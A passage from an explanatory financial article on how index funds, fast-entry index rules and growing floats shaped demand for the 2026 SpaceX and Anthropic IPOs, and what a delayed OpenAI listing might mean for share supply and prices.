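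Funds don't need to guess the date. Once the S-1 appears on EDGAR, they will probably have at least three weeks before they must pay for any shares. In the earlier example, holding cash for more than 18 days cost a fund more than selling in a rush, so a fund loses little by waiting for OpenAI to publish the S-1.

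## Why would index funds have to buy the shares?

An active fund can skip OpenAI's IPO if its managers dislike the prospectus, but an index fund has to buy the shares at whatever price they trade if OpenAI enters its index. The index providers, the firms that compile the indexes, therefore largely determine when these funds buy and how much.

### How an index sets a company's weight

Most big US indexes weight companies by float, the shares that outsiders can trade. A company's weight is the market value of its float divided by the total for all companies in the index. A fund that copies these weights owns the same fraction of every company's float. When prices move, the fund's holdings and the index move together, so the fund doesn't need to trade.

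When a company joins the index, a fund's holdings no longer match it, because the fund owns none of the new company's shares. Suppose that the funds tracking an index together own 20% of every member's float, and a company worth $1 trillion joins with a float of 5%. Its float is worth $50 billion, so the funds must buy 20% of that, or $10 billion of shares. If the index is worth $65 trillion, they pay for these shares by selling about 0.08% of each of their other holdings.

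An index fund isn't legally required to buy a company's shares on the day the company joins the index, but leaving them out is in effect a bet against the company. If the share price of a company with a 1% weight in the index doubled, a fund without those shares would fall about one percentage point behind the index.

The trackers do most of their buying later, as the float grows. Large IPOs that began with average floats below 10% had floats of around 46% a year later, according to Goldman Sachs data in Bloomberg's *AI’s mega stock deals raise specter of more shares than buyers* (2026). If the company in the example follows that path and its share price stays the same, its float grows to $460 billion and the trackers must hold $92 billion. They buy $82 billion of that after their first purchase, mainly once the lockup has ended. The exact sums are slightly lower because the trackers spread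 the same money over a larger index. Sen reported that Flood, the Goldman trader whose note prompted the May story, also expected small weights that grow with the float.

In the example, $410 billion of shares become tradable, whether or not their holders want to sell, and the trackers must buy a fifth of them. If most holders keep their shares, the trackers have to bid for the few on sale. If everyone sells, other investors must buy the remaining four-fifths, so index buying would offset only part of the selling when a lockup ends.

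### Which providers changed their rules?

By May 27, the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, was rolling out rules to admit giant new companies sooner. Sen wrote that day that the S&P 500 was doing the same, but S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) had only asked for opinions on proposals it made in April. These included cutting the waiting period from 12 months to six and waiving the minimum float for very large companies.

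On June 4, S&P Dow Jones Indices rejected the proposals, saying that size alone should not earn a company an exception. A new company must still trade for 12 months before it can join the S&P 500, and at least 10% of its shares must be in the float. It must also report a profit under US accounting rules in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined.

The same notice did loosen the entry rules for two broader indexes, the S&P Total Market Index and the Dow Jones U.S. Total Stock Market Index, effective June 8. A company with a float below 10% can now enter them if that float is worth at least a tenth of the total market value of the index's 100th-largest company. A newcomer that passes this test can use the existing fast track, which gives funds five business days' notice.

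Nasdaq's new rules for the Nasdaq-100 took effect on May 1. A newly listed company qualifies for fast entry if its market value would place it among the index's 40 largest members, which in March meant more than about $100 billion. Nasdaq ranks the company on its seventh trading day, announces the result on the tenth and normally adds it after the market closes on the fifteenth (Nasdaq, 2026). The index can temporarily have more than 100 members because no existing member has to leave, according to Nasdaq's *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026).

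On May 26, FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 1000 index of large US companies, set a wait of five trading days for IPOs whose float alone is worth more than the entire 500th-largest US company, according to its *Market Consultation* (2026). That threshold was $17.5 billion, according to *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026), and no IPO of the previous five years would have passed it. Outside investors must have at least 5% of the shares and 5% of the votes, but a company that falls short because of a lockup can still enter if the lockup's end will bring it above both minimums within 12 months.

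| Index | Size needed for fast entry | Usual wait | Small floats | Profit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | Market value among the 40 largest members | 15 trading days | No minimum, but a limit on weight | None |
| Russell 1000 | Float worth more than about $17.5 billion | 5 trading days | At least 5% of shares and votes within 12 months | None |
| S&P Total Market Index | Set by its existing fast-track rules | 5 business days after the announcement | At least 10%, or a float that is large in dollars | None |
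| S&P 500 | No fast entry | 12 months | At least 10% | Profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four |

Press accounts also misstated the profit tests. The Nasdaq-100 normally requires at least three months of trading history, not three months of profitability as Al Jazeera's *SpaceX shares slide as it joins the tech-heavy Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports. SpaceX joined the index after a net loss of $4.94 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026).

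### When could OpenAI get in?

OpenAI's losses would keep it out of the S&P 500 but few other indexes. If its shares first traded on Thursday, April 1, 2027, at a market value of $1 trillion and with a 5% float, it could enter the Russell 1000 after the close on April 7 and the S&P Total Market Index at around the same time. It could enter the Nasdaq-100 on April 22 if it had listed on Nasdaq rather than the New York Stock Exchange.

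OpenAI could not join the S&P 500 before April 2028. To join then, it would also need four quarters that add up to a profit, which looks unlikely for a company that projected it would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. Friar said OpenAI would be among the 15 biggest companies in the S&P 500, but she was comparing sizes, and OpenAI could be that large for years without joining the index.

FTSE Russell's voting rule could matter if OpenAI gives public shareholders very few votes, but the rule is easy to meet. SpaceX was expected to pass it even though Musk has about 82.4% of that company's votes, according to Quartz.

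Index funds would make the later purchases at scheduled index reviews. Nasdaq does not count locked-up shares until holders can sell them, and then updates the float only at a quarterly review. FTSE Russell does the same, while S&P's committee can spread a large increase over several steps. If OpenAI listed on April 1 with a single 180-day lockup, the lockup would end in late September, just after that month's review, so the biggest purchases would probably come in December 2027. An index fund that set aside cash for them in May 2026 would have done so 19 months early.

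### Why the Nasdaq-100 works differently

Nasdaq (2026) weights companies in the Nasdaq-100 by the market value of all their listed shares, including those that insiders hold, rather than by float. Since May it has weighted companies with small floats by three times the value of their float or by their full listed value, whichever is less.

Nasdaq illustrates the rule with a $1 trillion company whose 6% float is worth $60 billion. The company enters the index as if it were worth $180 billion, which would have given it a weight of about 1% in March. Funds with $600 billion tracking the index would buy $6 billion of its shares, or 10% of the float. According to Quartz (2026), more than $800 billion tracks the index, which would raise the purchase to at least $8 billion.

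Nasdaq first proposed a multiple of five, and cut it to three after asking for comments. Some commenters feared that funds would have to buy more shares than were available on the market. The example shows that they wouldn't, because trackers own only about 3% of an ordinary member's listed value. Five times that proportion would have been about a sixth of the float, and three times is about a tenth.

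With the 5% float in the earlier example, the same funds would buy about $5 billion of shares at first. Their holding would grow with the float, reaching about $33 billion once a third of the shares could trade. The company would then have its full weight in the index, so a further rise in float to 46% would require no more buying. Funds tracking a float-weighted index would have to keep buying as the float rose.

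Nasdaq calls the new method more conservative than the old one, which is true for some companies. Under the old rules, a company with a 12% float entered the index at its full listed value, and now it enters at 36% of that value. But the old rules barred any company with a float below 10%. SpaceX offered about 4% of its shares, so the old rules would have kept it out until its float had more than doubled. For the IPOs that prompted the argument, the change meant that index funds had to buy sooner.

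### The case against fast entry

Critics object that savers have to buy before the market has had time to settle on a price. Members of the public sent the SEC a form letter, *Letter Type B*, calling on Nasdaq to withdraw or redesign its plan, partly because a three-month wait gives investors time to test what a company is worth. The letter also objected to the original multiple of five. Another letter to the SEC asked for a published analysis of the rules' effect on the market.

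Shortly before SpaceX listed, ETF.com's *Rob Arnott* (2026) reported a more dramatic prediction from Rob Arnott, the founder of the investment firm Research Affiliates. He said SpaceX's market value could climb from about $2 trillion to $10 trillion as funds that ignore price competed for the few shares available to trade and options traders added to the demand. This demand would stop once the lockups had ended and SpaceX had reached its full weight in the indexes, and the price would then depend on the company's business.

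The S&P 500 weights companies by float, the shares available for public trading, so funds that track it would not have to buy more SpaceX shares than are on the market. In ETF.com's scenario, the index instead admits SpaceX at its full market value, and the funds need about 25% of the company when only 4% of its shares are on the market. S&P had also refused to admit SpaceX early.

Arnott gives the example of the carmaker Tesla, which joined the S&P 500 in late 2020 after four profitable quarters in a row. By then, its shares had risen more than 500% since investors realized it would be added. He takes this as a warning about what happens when traders know that index funds will have to buy. But the funds paid the higher price because they had waited, and index providers concluded from this that they should add companies sooner.

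Marco Sammon, who studies index investing at Harvard Business School, has a narrower objection that is easier to test. Hedge funds and other traders normally build up a position over weeks and sell it to index funds on the day of entry, which spreads out the effect on the price. A short wait before entry gives them less time, so the same purchase moves the price more and the price then falls back. 赵 describes this argument in *拉高股价？SpaceX上市15天后，预计指数基金将持有30%流通股！*, along with a forecast from Intropic, a London firm that predicts index changes, that index funds would own about 30% of SpaceX's float after 15 trading days, compared with 4% under the old rules.

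Intropic also warned of a feedback loop. The amount that funds must buy depends on the company's market value on the ranking date, and traders who buy ahead of the funds can push that value up.

Another complaint is that insiders get to sell to savers. This applies more to the index funds' later purchases, which follow directly from insiders becoming free to sell. When the funds first buy, most insiders are still barred from selling, and the likely sellers are investors who received shares in the IPO.

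### The case for it

The providers reply that an index misrepresents the market if it leaves out one of the country's largest companies. Yoshimoto and McCarthy add in *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell* that fast entry lets tracking funds take part in a big IPO closer to the day of listing. They also note that the FTSE 100, the main index of large British companies, has had a fast-entry rule since 1984. Nasdaq argues that companies are now older and better known when they list, and that heavy trading in their shares should quickly establish a fair price.

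Leaving out a newly listed company distorts a float-weighted index only slightly at first. FTSE Russell estimated before the listing that SpaceX would make up 0.11% of the Russell 1000. If the shares had doubled while the index left them out, it would have understated the market's gain by about 0.11 percentage points. S&P decided that the S&P 500 already covers enough of the market without exceptions, and made its concession in the total-market indexes, which are meant to cover everything.

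Those small weights also limit the harm to savers. If funds overpaid by 5%, someone with $100,000 in a Russell 1000 fund would hold about $110 of SpaceX and lose roughly $5. In a Nasdaq-100 fund, at the 1.34% weight that Al Jazeera reported, the loss would be about $65. But across the $800 billion tracking that index, the loss would total about half a billion dollars, which would go to whoever sold the shares.

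Asset managers mostly supported Nasdaq's plan, while several individual investors opposed it in nearly identical letters. The managers' support is weaker evidence for the plan than it might seem, because if an index adds a company at an inflated price, the fund's returns fall along with the index's, and the managers look no worse even though their investors lose money.

Nasdaq also has an interest, because it runs an exchange that competes for listings. SpaceX had lobbied for a waiver for very large companies, according to Al Jazeera. Sammon thinks rivalry between index providers explains much of the hurry.

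### What happened when SpaceX joined

SpaceX first traded on June 12, too close to the Russell indexes' scheduled June overhaul to be added after the usual five days. Funds tracking those indexes prepared to buy billions of dollars of its shares on June 26, according to Reuters' *Russell rebalance could add to SpaceX volatility* (2026). The Nasdaq-100 added SpaceX before the market opened on July 7, and the shares fell 5.4% that day.

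Index buying may still have affected the price, despite the fall. Funds normally buy at the close before an entry takes effect, in this case on July 6, and traders had known the date for more than a week. Under Sammon's account, the price would rise beforehand and drop afterwards. But other technology shares also fell on July 7 because investors were worried about how long the AI boom would last, and one day of trading isn't enough to separate the two causes. SpaceX was worth about $2 trillion at the time, so the fast entries had not set off the surge in Arnott's scenario.

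The size of the purchase is also unclear. The $4.3 billion figure that circulated after the listing matches a J.P. Morgan forecast, which Quartz reported along with a projected weight below 1%. A weight of 1.34% on $800 billion would mean nearly $11 billion. Nasdaq's formula supports the higher weight, since three times a float of about $80 billion is $240 billion, or 1.3% of the index at March values. Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026) puts the SpaceX purchase at about $8.5 billion.

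Ehsan (2026) reported in *Index Funds Are Being Forced to Buy SpaceX Whether They Want It* that the Nasdaq-100's quarterly review in September made the funds buy more SpaceX shares. SpaceX's lockup ends in stages, so the float and the funds' holdings grow in steps.

### Do shares usually rise when they join an index?

Companies joining the S&P 500 used to see their shares beat the expected return by a wide margin. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2022) found that the average margin was 3.4% in the 1980s, 7.6% in the 1990s and only 0.8% in the most recent decade, even though index funds had grown enormously. An analysis of data since 2015, published by Advisor Perspectives (2025), found that the premium had returned and attributed much of it to individual traders.

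Companies that join the S&P 500 have usually traded for at least a year, so they are a poor guide to fast entry. Sammon and his Harvard colleague Chris Murray studied new listings that entered the indexes of another provider, CRSP, on a fast track. These shares returned about 5% more than expected around their entry, according to Mellon's *Market Observations*, and 赵 reports that they lost that gain within three weeks. This is the best available evidence that fast entry costs savers money. But SpaceX and OpenAI are far larger than typical new listings, so the effect on their shares could be larger or smaller.

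Arnott and Wu (2026) report a much bigger loss. Companies that an index added and later dropped typically lagged the market by two-thirds after joining. But indexes tend to drop companies because their shares have fallen, so a sample of dropped companies was bound to show poor returns. Investors can't use it to predict how a newly added company will perform.

Nasdaq's rule will soon be tested a second time. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100 just weeks after its market* (2026), and J.P. Morgan expects index funds to buy more than $12 billion of its shares, according to Parekh. Anthropic would normally have joined after the close on December 10, but Nasdaq combined its entry with the annual overhaul of the index. Traders therefore have 11 trading days to prepare after the announcement instead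 of the usual five. If Sammon is right about short waits, the extra time should reduce both the jump in price and the later fall.

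## Is there enough money to buy so many new shares?

Index funds pay for a new company's shares by selling some of their others, so they bring no new money to the market. In June 2026 investors worried that other buyers wouldn't bring enough. Bloomberg reported on June 7 that the IPOs of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could together add close to $4 trillion of market value to US exchanges. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also planned to sell $85 billion of stock. Ano Kuhanathan, a researcher at the insurer Allianz Trade, called it "a huge supply event". Two weeks later Snider, the strategist, said in a Goldman Sachs (2026) podcast that the supply of new shares was investors' main fear, ahead of AI and the economy.

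The market can't run out of money, because the cash spent on shares goes to whoever sells them. Alphabet spends the cash from its new shares on data centres, while an early SpaceX employee who sells shares to a fund may put the cash into other shares. Every share on offer finds a buyer at some price, but nobody knows how far prices must fall before investors will hold all the extra shares. Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian told Goldman Sachs in July that "we're going to keep issuing more shares until the price goes down".

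### Three measures of one company

The optimists and the pessimists disagreed less than it seemed, because they measured different things. The $4 trillion is total market value, so it includes shares that nobody has to buy. Deutsche Bank replied that even the largest of the IPOs equals just over 0.1% of the S&P 500's market value, according to *How big is the coming wave?*, a client note from the Swiss bank Syz Group. That figure counts only the shares sold in the IPO.

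Goldman expected roughly $1 trillion of extra shares to come onto the market by 2027, because the floats of large IPOs tend to grow to around 46% within a year of listing.

SpaceX planned to raise $75 billion at a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to Morningstar (2026). At that price, the three measures come out as follows, against an S&P 500 worth about $60 trillion:

| SpaceX | What it counts | Amount | Compared with the S&P 500 |
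|---|---|---|---|
| Cash raised on day one | The 4.3% of shares sold in the IPO | $75 billion | 0.1% |
| Shares freed later | Growth in the float from 4.3% to 46% | $730 billion | 1.2% |
| Total market value | All shares, tradable or not | $1.75 trillion | 2.9% |

The shares freed later are worth nearly ten times as much as those sold in the IPO, so they could matter most for prices. Their sales are also the hardest to forecast, because holders may not want to sell. A founder who wants to keep control of a company, for example, won't sell much.

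The 0.1% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because Deutsche Bank's own model suggests that a large IPO could by itself lower the whole market by around 1%, Syz Group reports. At that rate, SpaceX's $75 billion sale would reduce the value of the S&P 500 by $600 billion, eight times the size of the sale. This is possible if most investors rarely change how much they hold in shares, because the few who do will want a lower price to buy more.

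Applying the same ratio to the $730 billion in the table would give a fall of nearly 10%, but Deutsche Bank did not forecast anything close to that. Some holders would keep their shares, some sellers would reinvest the proceeds, and companies would buy back their own shares in the meantime. The market already drops by 3% or more every month or two, so a 1% fall would be hard to notice.

### Why the optimists thought the money was there

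Nicholas Colas, co-founder of the research firm DataTrek, told clients that there was "plenty of capital available" for the year's IPOs and for stock sales by listed companies, according to Bloomberg. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Goldman Sachs that much of that money comes from US listed companies, which have been paying about $600 billion a year in dividends and spending about $1 trillion a year buying back their own shares. Shareholders have to put that $1.6 trillion somewhere, and SpaceX's IPO would take less than 5% of it.

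Snider expected companies to issue about $700 billion of shares in 2026, around 1% of the market's value and similar to the yearly average from 2015 to 2019. He expected buybacks to exceed $1 trillion. But ten days earlier, a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) gave Goldman's forecasts as $1.1 trillion of issuance and $1.3 trillion of buybacks. Goldman must have been counting issuance in two different ways. Buybacks exceed issuance in both versions, but on the column's figures, issuance would only have to be a fifth higher to match them.

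Households were another source of money. Ma (2026) reported in *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now* that Deutsche Bank's Jim Reid wrote that household balance sheets had plenty of room for new shares. In earlier cycles, households had sold more shares than they bought, but they had since become net buyers, according to Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026).

Later data supported Reid. Federal Reserve figures in 财联社's *高盛：明年，美股1.7万亿美元股票将迎来解禁* (2026) show that households bought at least a net $800 billion of shares in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the $431 billion that US companies had issued by early October. However, households can only buy what someone else sells or issues, so the figure shows who ended up with the shares, not how many more shares households would have bought at the same price.

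Professional investors had less cash to spare. BNY, a bank that looks after institutions' assets, said in its June note *Momentum, valuations and the IPO test* that their cash holdings were still declining, and US equity funds had little cash to begin with.

The historical evidence is mixed. Over the past three decades, US shares typically returned about 8% in three months and more than 20% in a year during waves of share issuance, according to Reid. He argued that strong markets lead companies to issue shares, and that the issuance does not make markets fall. But Jonas Goltermann of the research firm Capital Economics pointed out that issuance also surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, and that a bear market followed each time.

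Both can be right, since Reid measured returns during the waves and Goltermann looked at what came afterwards. Deutsche Bank's research also found that weaker returns eventually follow, according to Advisor Perspectives. But this is hard to trade on. Ritter said heavy issuance predicts poor returns only about 52% of the time. Lamont noted that in the 1990s the number of technology shares grew by 3% to 5% a year for several years before the market turned.

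The best objection to the optimists is that the AI boom both adds to the supply of shares and reduces demand for them. Companies that used to buy back shares now need the cash for data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent 64% less on buybacks than a year earlier, according to 虎嗅网's *解禁1.7万亿、回购1.7万亿，美股最大的一场对赌在2027* (2026). Other companies more than made up the difference, and total buybacks by S&P 500 companies rose 15% in the first half, 财联社 reports. But the market now depended on those other companies, and one of the biggest buyers among them, the bank JPMorgan Chase, said in October that it would cut its buybacks.

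### What happened from June to December

In May, Goldman expected all US IPOs in 2026 to raise $160 billion, according to Tickmill. SpaceX raised about $86 billion, including the underwriters' sale of extra shares, and Anthropic's IPO raised $93.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Together, the two sales raised nearly $180 billion, more than Goldman had forecast for the whole year, without counting OpenAI.

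Alphabet's $85 billion share sale probably reached the market more slowly than the headlines suggested. Bloomberg wrote that the company planned to sell mostly on the open market in the following quarter. *股票发行创纪录，高盛却看多标普冲8000* (龙, 2026) cites Goldman figures showing that US listed companies raised only $70 billion in total from follow-on share sales between April and June. Unless Goldman counts part of Alphabet's sale elsewhere, the company can't have completed it by the end of June.

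The Nasdaq-100 fell 4.8% on June 5, its worst day in more than a year, two days after Alphabet increased the size of its share sale. Part of that day's news was a report that Meta might also sell tens of billions of dollars of stock, after which its shares fell 5.5%. But a planned share sale can also make investors suspect that managers think the price is too high, so the drop may have had little to do with how much money was available. Reuters' *Global equity funds draw third weekly inflow as investors buy the dip* (2026) reported that investors used the fall to buy more technology shares.

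SpaceX's listing on June 12 was an easy test for the market. Global equity funds appear to have taken in more than $49 billion in the week to June 17, since Reuters' *Global equity fund inflows surge to three-week high on AI optimism* (2026) describes the $49.23 billion inflow in the week to July 8 as the largest since then. Inflows fell to $7.51 billion in the week to June 24. Reuters' *Tech weakness sends weekly global equity fund inflows sharply lower* (2026) attributes the drop to debt-funded technology spending and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to Goldman Sachs, the main US indexes were still at or close to record highs on June 22.

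(These inflows don't contradict the large withdrawals from US mutual funds in May and June. The weekly figures most likely include exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like shares and which have been drawing money away from mutual funds for years.)

On August 6, SpaceX's first lockup release freed about 910 million shares worth around $100 billion, which was more than the IPO had raised and more than doubled the float. The shares rose 6%, according to 虎嗅网, and the S&P 500 reached a record 7,757 that month. This is good evidence that a lockup release doesn't have to cause a crash, but weaker evidence that the shares were easy to absorb, because traders had known the date in advance and the price had already fallen a long way. According to Tickmill's summary of Goldman's research, shares in earlier IPOs also tended to weaken before a lockup ended and recover afterwards.

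The August release brought SpaceX's float to only about 12% of its about 13 billion shares. Most of the $730 billion in the table was still to come. The last held-back shares become tradable after the market closes on December 8, according to *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026).

### The November fall

Anthropic's listing coincided with the kind of market fall pessimists had predicted. The S&P 500 fell 2.03% on November 19, the day the shares began trading (The Straits Times, *Wall Street ends sharply lower*, 2026). The next day it fell nearly 2% more, while the Nasdaq Composite, which covers most shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell more than 3% and erased its gains for the year (Slashdot, *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains*, 2026). In the week to November 25, investors pulled $30.57 billion out of US equity funds, and withdrawals from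 global equity funds reached $22.73 billion, the most in 14 months (Faisal, *Investors Yanked $30.6 Billion From US Stock Funds*, 2026).

Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, told Reuters that the money going into Anthropic "is coming from somewhere". The fund figures could partly reflect that, because they don't distinguish investors who sold funds to buy Anthropic shares directly from those who left the stock market. All the money withdrawn from US funds that week would have covered about a quarter of the $119.5 billion that Anthropic and its co-founders raised, including a $26 billion private placement.

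The losses among the largest companies also suggest that some investors switched to Anthropic from companies that own part of it. *The Anthropic IPO Went Fine But Stocks Crashed Anyway* (Spivak, 2026) lists falls of almost 4% for Amazon and nearly 3% for Alphabet on Anthropic's first day of trading, compared with 1.6% for Microsoft and 1% for Apple. Amazon and Alphabet both own stakes in Anthropic, and Syz Group had recommended them before the listing as a way to invest in it indirectly. Investors had less use for these substitutes once they could buy Anthropic's shares. Those shares closed 17% above the offer price that day, which should have helped the company's part-owners. However, this evidence covers only one day and a handful of companies, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 2.5%.

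Most of the evidence suggests that the market fell for reasons other than investors raising cash for Anthropic's IPO. The S&P 500 fell from 7,811 in early October to 7,324 at the close on November 18, before anyone could trade Anthropic's shares. Spivak dates the selling to early October, weeks before the company published its prospectus. Investors also had other bad news. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been ousted, the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections threatened to make data centres harder to build, and market prices implied a 94% chance of a December interest rate rise. Taiwan's market dropped 6.7% on November 20, which is much easier to explain by fears about demand for chips than by US funds raising cash for an IPO.

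The fall was also brief. According to *Nobody Knows Anything* (Kunimoto, 2026), the S&P 500 was back at 7,297 by November 27, less than half a percent below its close before Anthropic's first day. All of Anthropic's new shares were still on the market, so the fall may have had mostly other causes, or the effect of the extra supply may have worn off within days. Good news that week could also have hidden a lasting effect of about 1%, the size Deutsche Bank's model suggests.

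SpaceX and Anthropic sold similar amounts of stock in their IPOs. The stock market was near record highs after SpaceX's sale and falling around Anthropic's, so the amount of new stock can't have decided the market's direction.

### What OpenAI's delay changed

OpenAI and Anthropic each hoped to raise about $60 billion at a market value above $1 trillion, according to press reports cited in *AI IPOs 101* (Cox, 2026), a Deutsche Bank report dated July 1. Syz Group had expected OpenAI to list around September, so the company's postponement removed roughly $60 billion from the year's supply of new shares, or 9% of the $675 billion that Goldman expected US companies to raise in 2026.

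There was no second giant IPO in the autumn, but Anthropic and its co-founders raised $119.5 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic and OpenAI together had been expected to raise on the terms reported in the summer.

The delay also moves OpenAI's sale into a year when more shares will become available to sell. Goldman expects lockups on about $1.7 trillion of US shares to end in 2027, and companies to issue $600 billion of new shares. It also expects companies to spend $1.7 trillion on buybacks, or more than $2 trillion including cash takeovers. That would be enough to buy all the new shares and about four-fifths of the unlocked ones. They could absorb somewhat less in practice, because companies use part of their buybacks to offset the shares they give employees.

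Goldman concluded that the extra supply would weigh on share prices but not end the bull market. Hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones looked at the same numbers and compared 2027 to the years from 2000 to 2002, when new shares kept reaching the market after the internet bubble burst. He said he might bet against the market all year, according to 虎嗅网.

Goldman's $1.7 trillion covers shares that companies issued recently, so it probably leaves out OpenAI. A $60 billion sale would be about a third of the $175 billion that Goldman expects all US IPOs to raise in 2027. If OpenAI listed in the spring at a $1 trillion valuation and its float grew to 46% over the following year, about $400 billion more of its shares would become tradable.

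## How did the SpaceX and Anthropic listings turn out for investors?

Funds that kept cash ready for the giant IPOs of 2026 could spend it on SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November. By December 4, SpaceX shares bought at the offer price had lost about 3%, while Anthropic shares bought at the offer price had gained about 52%. Both stocks traded below their offer prices at times, so a fund that had no cash ready or received no shares could have bought either one for less by waiting.

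### What the two companies sold

SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The company had proposed that single price before its roadshow instead of the usual price range. Renaissance Capital (2026), a research firm that follows IPOs, thought this and the short roadshow might mean that SpaceX had already secured large commitments from investors.

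Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83. In both the SpaceX and Anthropic listings, the underwriters then sold 15% more shares through the greenshoe, an option to buy extra shares from the company at the offer price.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Shares in the main offering | 555.6 million | 980 million |
| Extra shares (greenshoe) | 83.3 million | 147 million |
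| Total raised before fees | $86.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Market value at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Part of the company sold | Just under 5% | About 6% |
| First trade | $150 | $111.50 |
| First-day close | $161.11 | About $97 |

SpaceX's market value in the table comes from Xinhua's *U.S.-NEW YORK-SPACEX-IPO* (2026). Anthropic's is based on an Associated Press report, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after its shares rose 17% on the first day. That valuation implies about 18 billion shares.

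Anthropic's IPO is the largest on record, but press comparisons slightly exaggerate its lead. 金融界's *Anthropic行使超额配股权 集资金额将达935亿美元* (2026) compares Anthropic's $93.5 billion with SpaceX's $85.7 billion. Anthropic's figure includes underwriters' fees, which appear to have been deducted from SpaceX's. SpaceX received $134.10 a share after the underwriters took 90 cents, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*, and 638.9 million shares at that price come to $85.7 billion.

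Nearly all the money raised went to the companies. Anthropic (2026) received $91.6 billion of its total, and existing shareholders who sold received the other $2 billion or so. Buyers who worry about insiders selling in an IPO had little reason for concern, at least on the first day.

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately at the same $83. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing power. These companies can profit from Anthropic's spending as well as from its shares, so their purchase is weaker evidence that $83 was a good price than a fund manager's order would be. OpenAI could try to sell shares to its own suppliers in the same way.

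Anthropic's IPO buyers paid about 40% more per share than investors in its last private round, if its share count changed little in between. That round, in May, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In a June note quoted in *After SpaceX, more mega-IPOs are on deck* (Rogers, 2026), Michael Landsberg, chief investment officer of a wealth management firm, had complained that "a lot of the easy money has been made" before ordinary investors get access to such companies.

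### Who wanted the shares, and who got them?

The best measure of demand would be the order book, but neither SpaceX's pricing announcement nor Anthropic's closing announcement gives its size.

The first day of trading gives a rougher measure. By the close, investors who received SpaceX shares at $135 had a combined paper gain of $16.7 billion, and those who received Anthropic shares had gained about $16 billion. SpaceX's underwriters earned about $575 million in fees, so the discount in the offer price cost the company nearly 30 times as much as the banks did. That overstates the loss a little, because SpaceX probably could not have sold all 639 million shares at the closing price of $161. But its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), published for buyers in the European Union, allowed it to charge up to $162.

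SpaceX sought individual investors far more than most companies do. Press reports said it would reserve up to 30% of the main offering for them, or $22.5 billion in shares, but Renaissance Capital notes that the company's filing did not confirm the figure. Individuals could apply in Japan and ten other countries, including Australia and Switzerland, according to *SpaceX $75 billion IPO*, a notice from the underwriters' lawyers, Davis Polk. The broker Marex ran a separate offer in Britain. The EU prospectus covered at most 55.6 million shares, a tenth of the main offering, and buyers may have received fewer. Anthropic's closing announcement doesn't separate individual buyers from institutions.

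Some active managers chose to stay out. Todd Ahlsten, chief investment officer of the fund company Parnassus, wrote that the firm was very unlikely to take part in the giant IPOs. He wanted to know how durable the companies' advantages were and how much future growth the price already included. He also expected hype and the small number of tradable shares to push prices up in early trading. A manager who expected this had some reason to keep cash for later instead of saving it for the first day.

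### What the greenshoe did

The greenshoe is named after the Green Shoe Manufacturing Company, an American shoemaker whose share sale in the 1960s was the first to use one. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its underwriters owed investors 147 million shares that they did not yet have.

Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day. Buying 147 million shares on the exchange at that price would have cost the underwriters $2.1 billion more than using their option to buy them from Anthropic, so they used the option in full. This raised an extra $12.2 billion for Anthropic and slightly increased its number of shares.

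The exercise also removed a possible source of support for the price, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic announced it before the market opened on the second day of trading. When the shares fell below $83 the following week, the underwriters no longer owed shares, so they had no need to buy. If they had waited and bought all 147 million shares on the exchange at an average of $80, they would have added $11.8 billion of demand while the price was falling and kept a profit of $441 million, but Anthropic would not have received the $12.2 billion from the exercise.

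Underwriters almost automatically exercise their option to buy extra shares in full when a stock trades well above its offer price in the first days, so full exercise is weak evidence of lasting demand. SpaceX's underwriters had 30 days to decide on their option, which added $11.25 billion to the company's total. About a month after the IPO, SpaceX's shares were back at the offer price.

### SpaceX: up by two-thirds, then back to the start

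SpaceX's shares opened at $150 on June 12, according to CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). They closed that day at $161.11, which valued the company at about $2.1 trillion, according to HNGN's *SpaceX Jumps 19% in Its Nasdaq Debut* (2026). The price later passed $225, two-thirds above the offer price of $135, but by mid-July it had fallen back to about $135.

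The fall erased more than $1 trillion of market value, according to 智通财经. Most of that value belonged to insiders who weren't yet allowed to sell. The 639 million shares from the IPO lost about $57 billion as the price fell from $225 to $135, roughly a twentieth of the total loss.

Index funds bought SpaceX shares during this swing. The company was worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $150 a share, when it joined the Nasdaq-100 in early July, so funds tracking that index were probably down about 10% on their purchase within two weeks. Critics of fast entry had warned of such losses, but one stock's fall in a month when investors were nervous isn't enough to show whether they were right.

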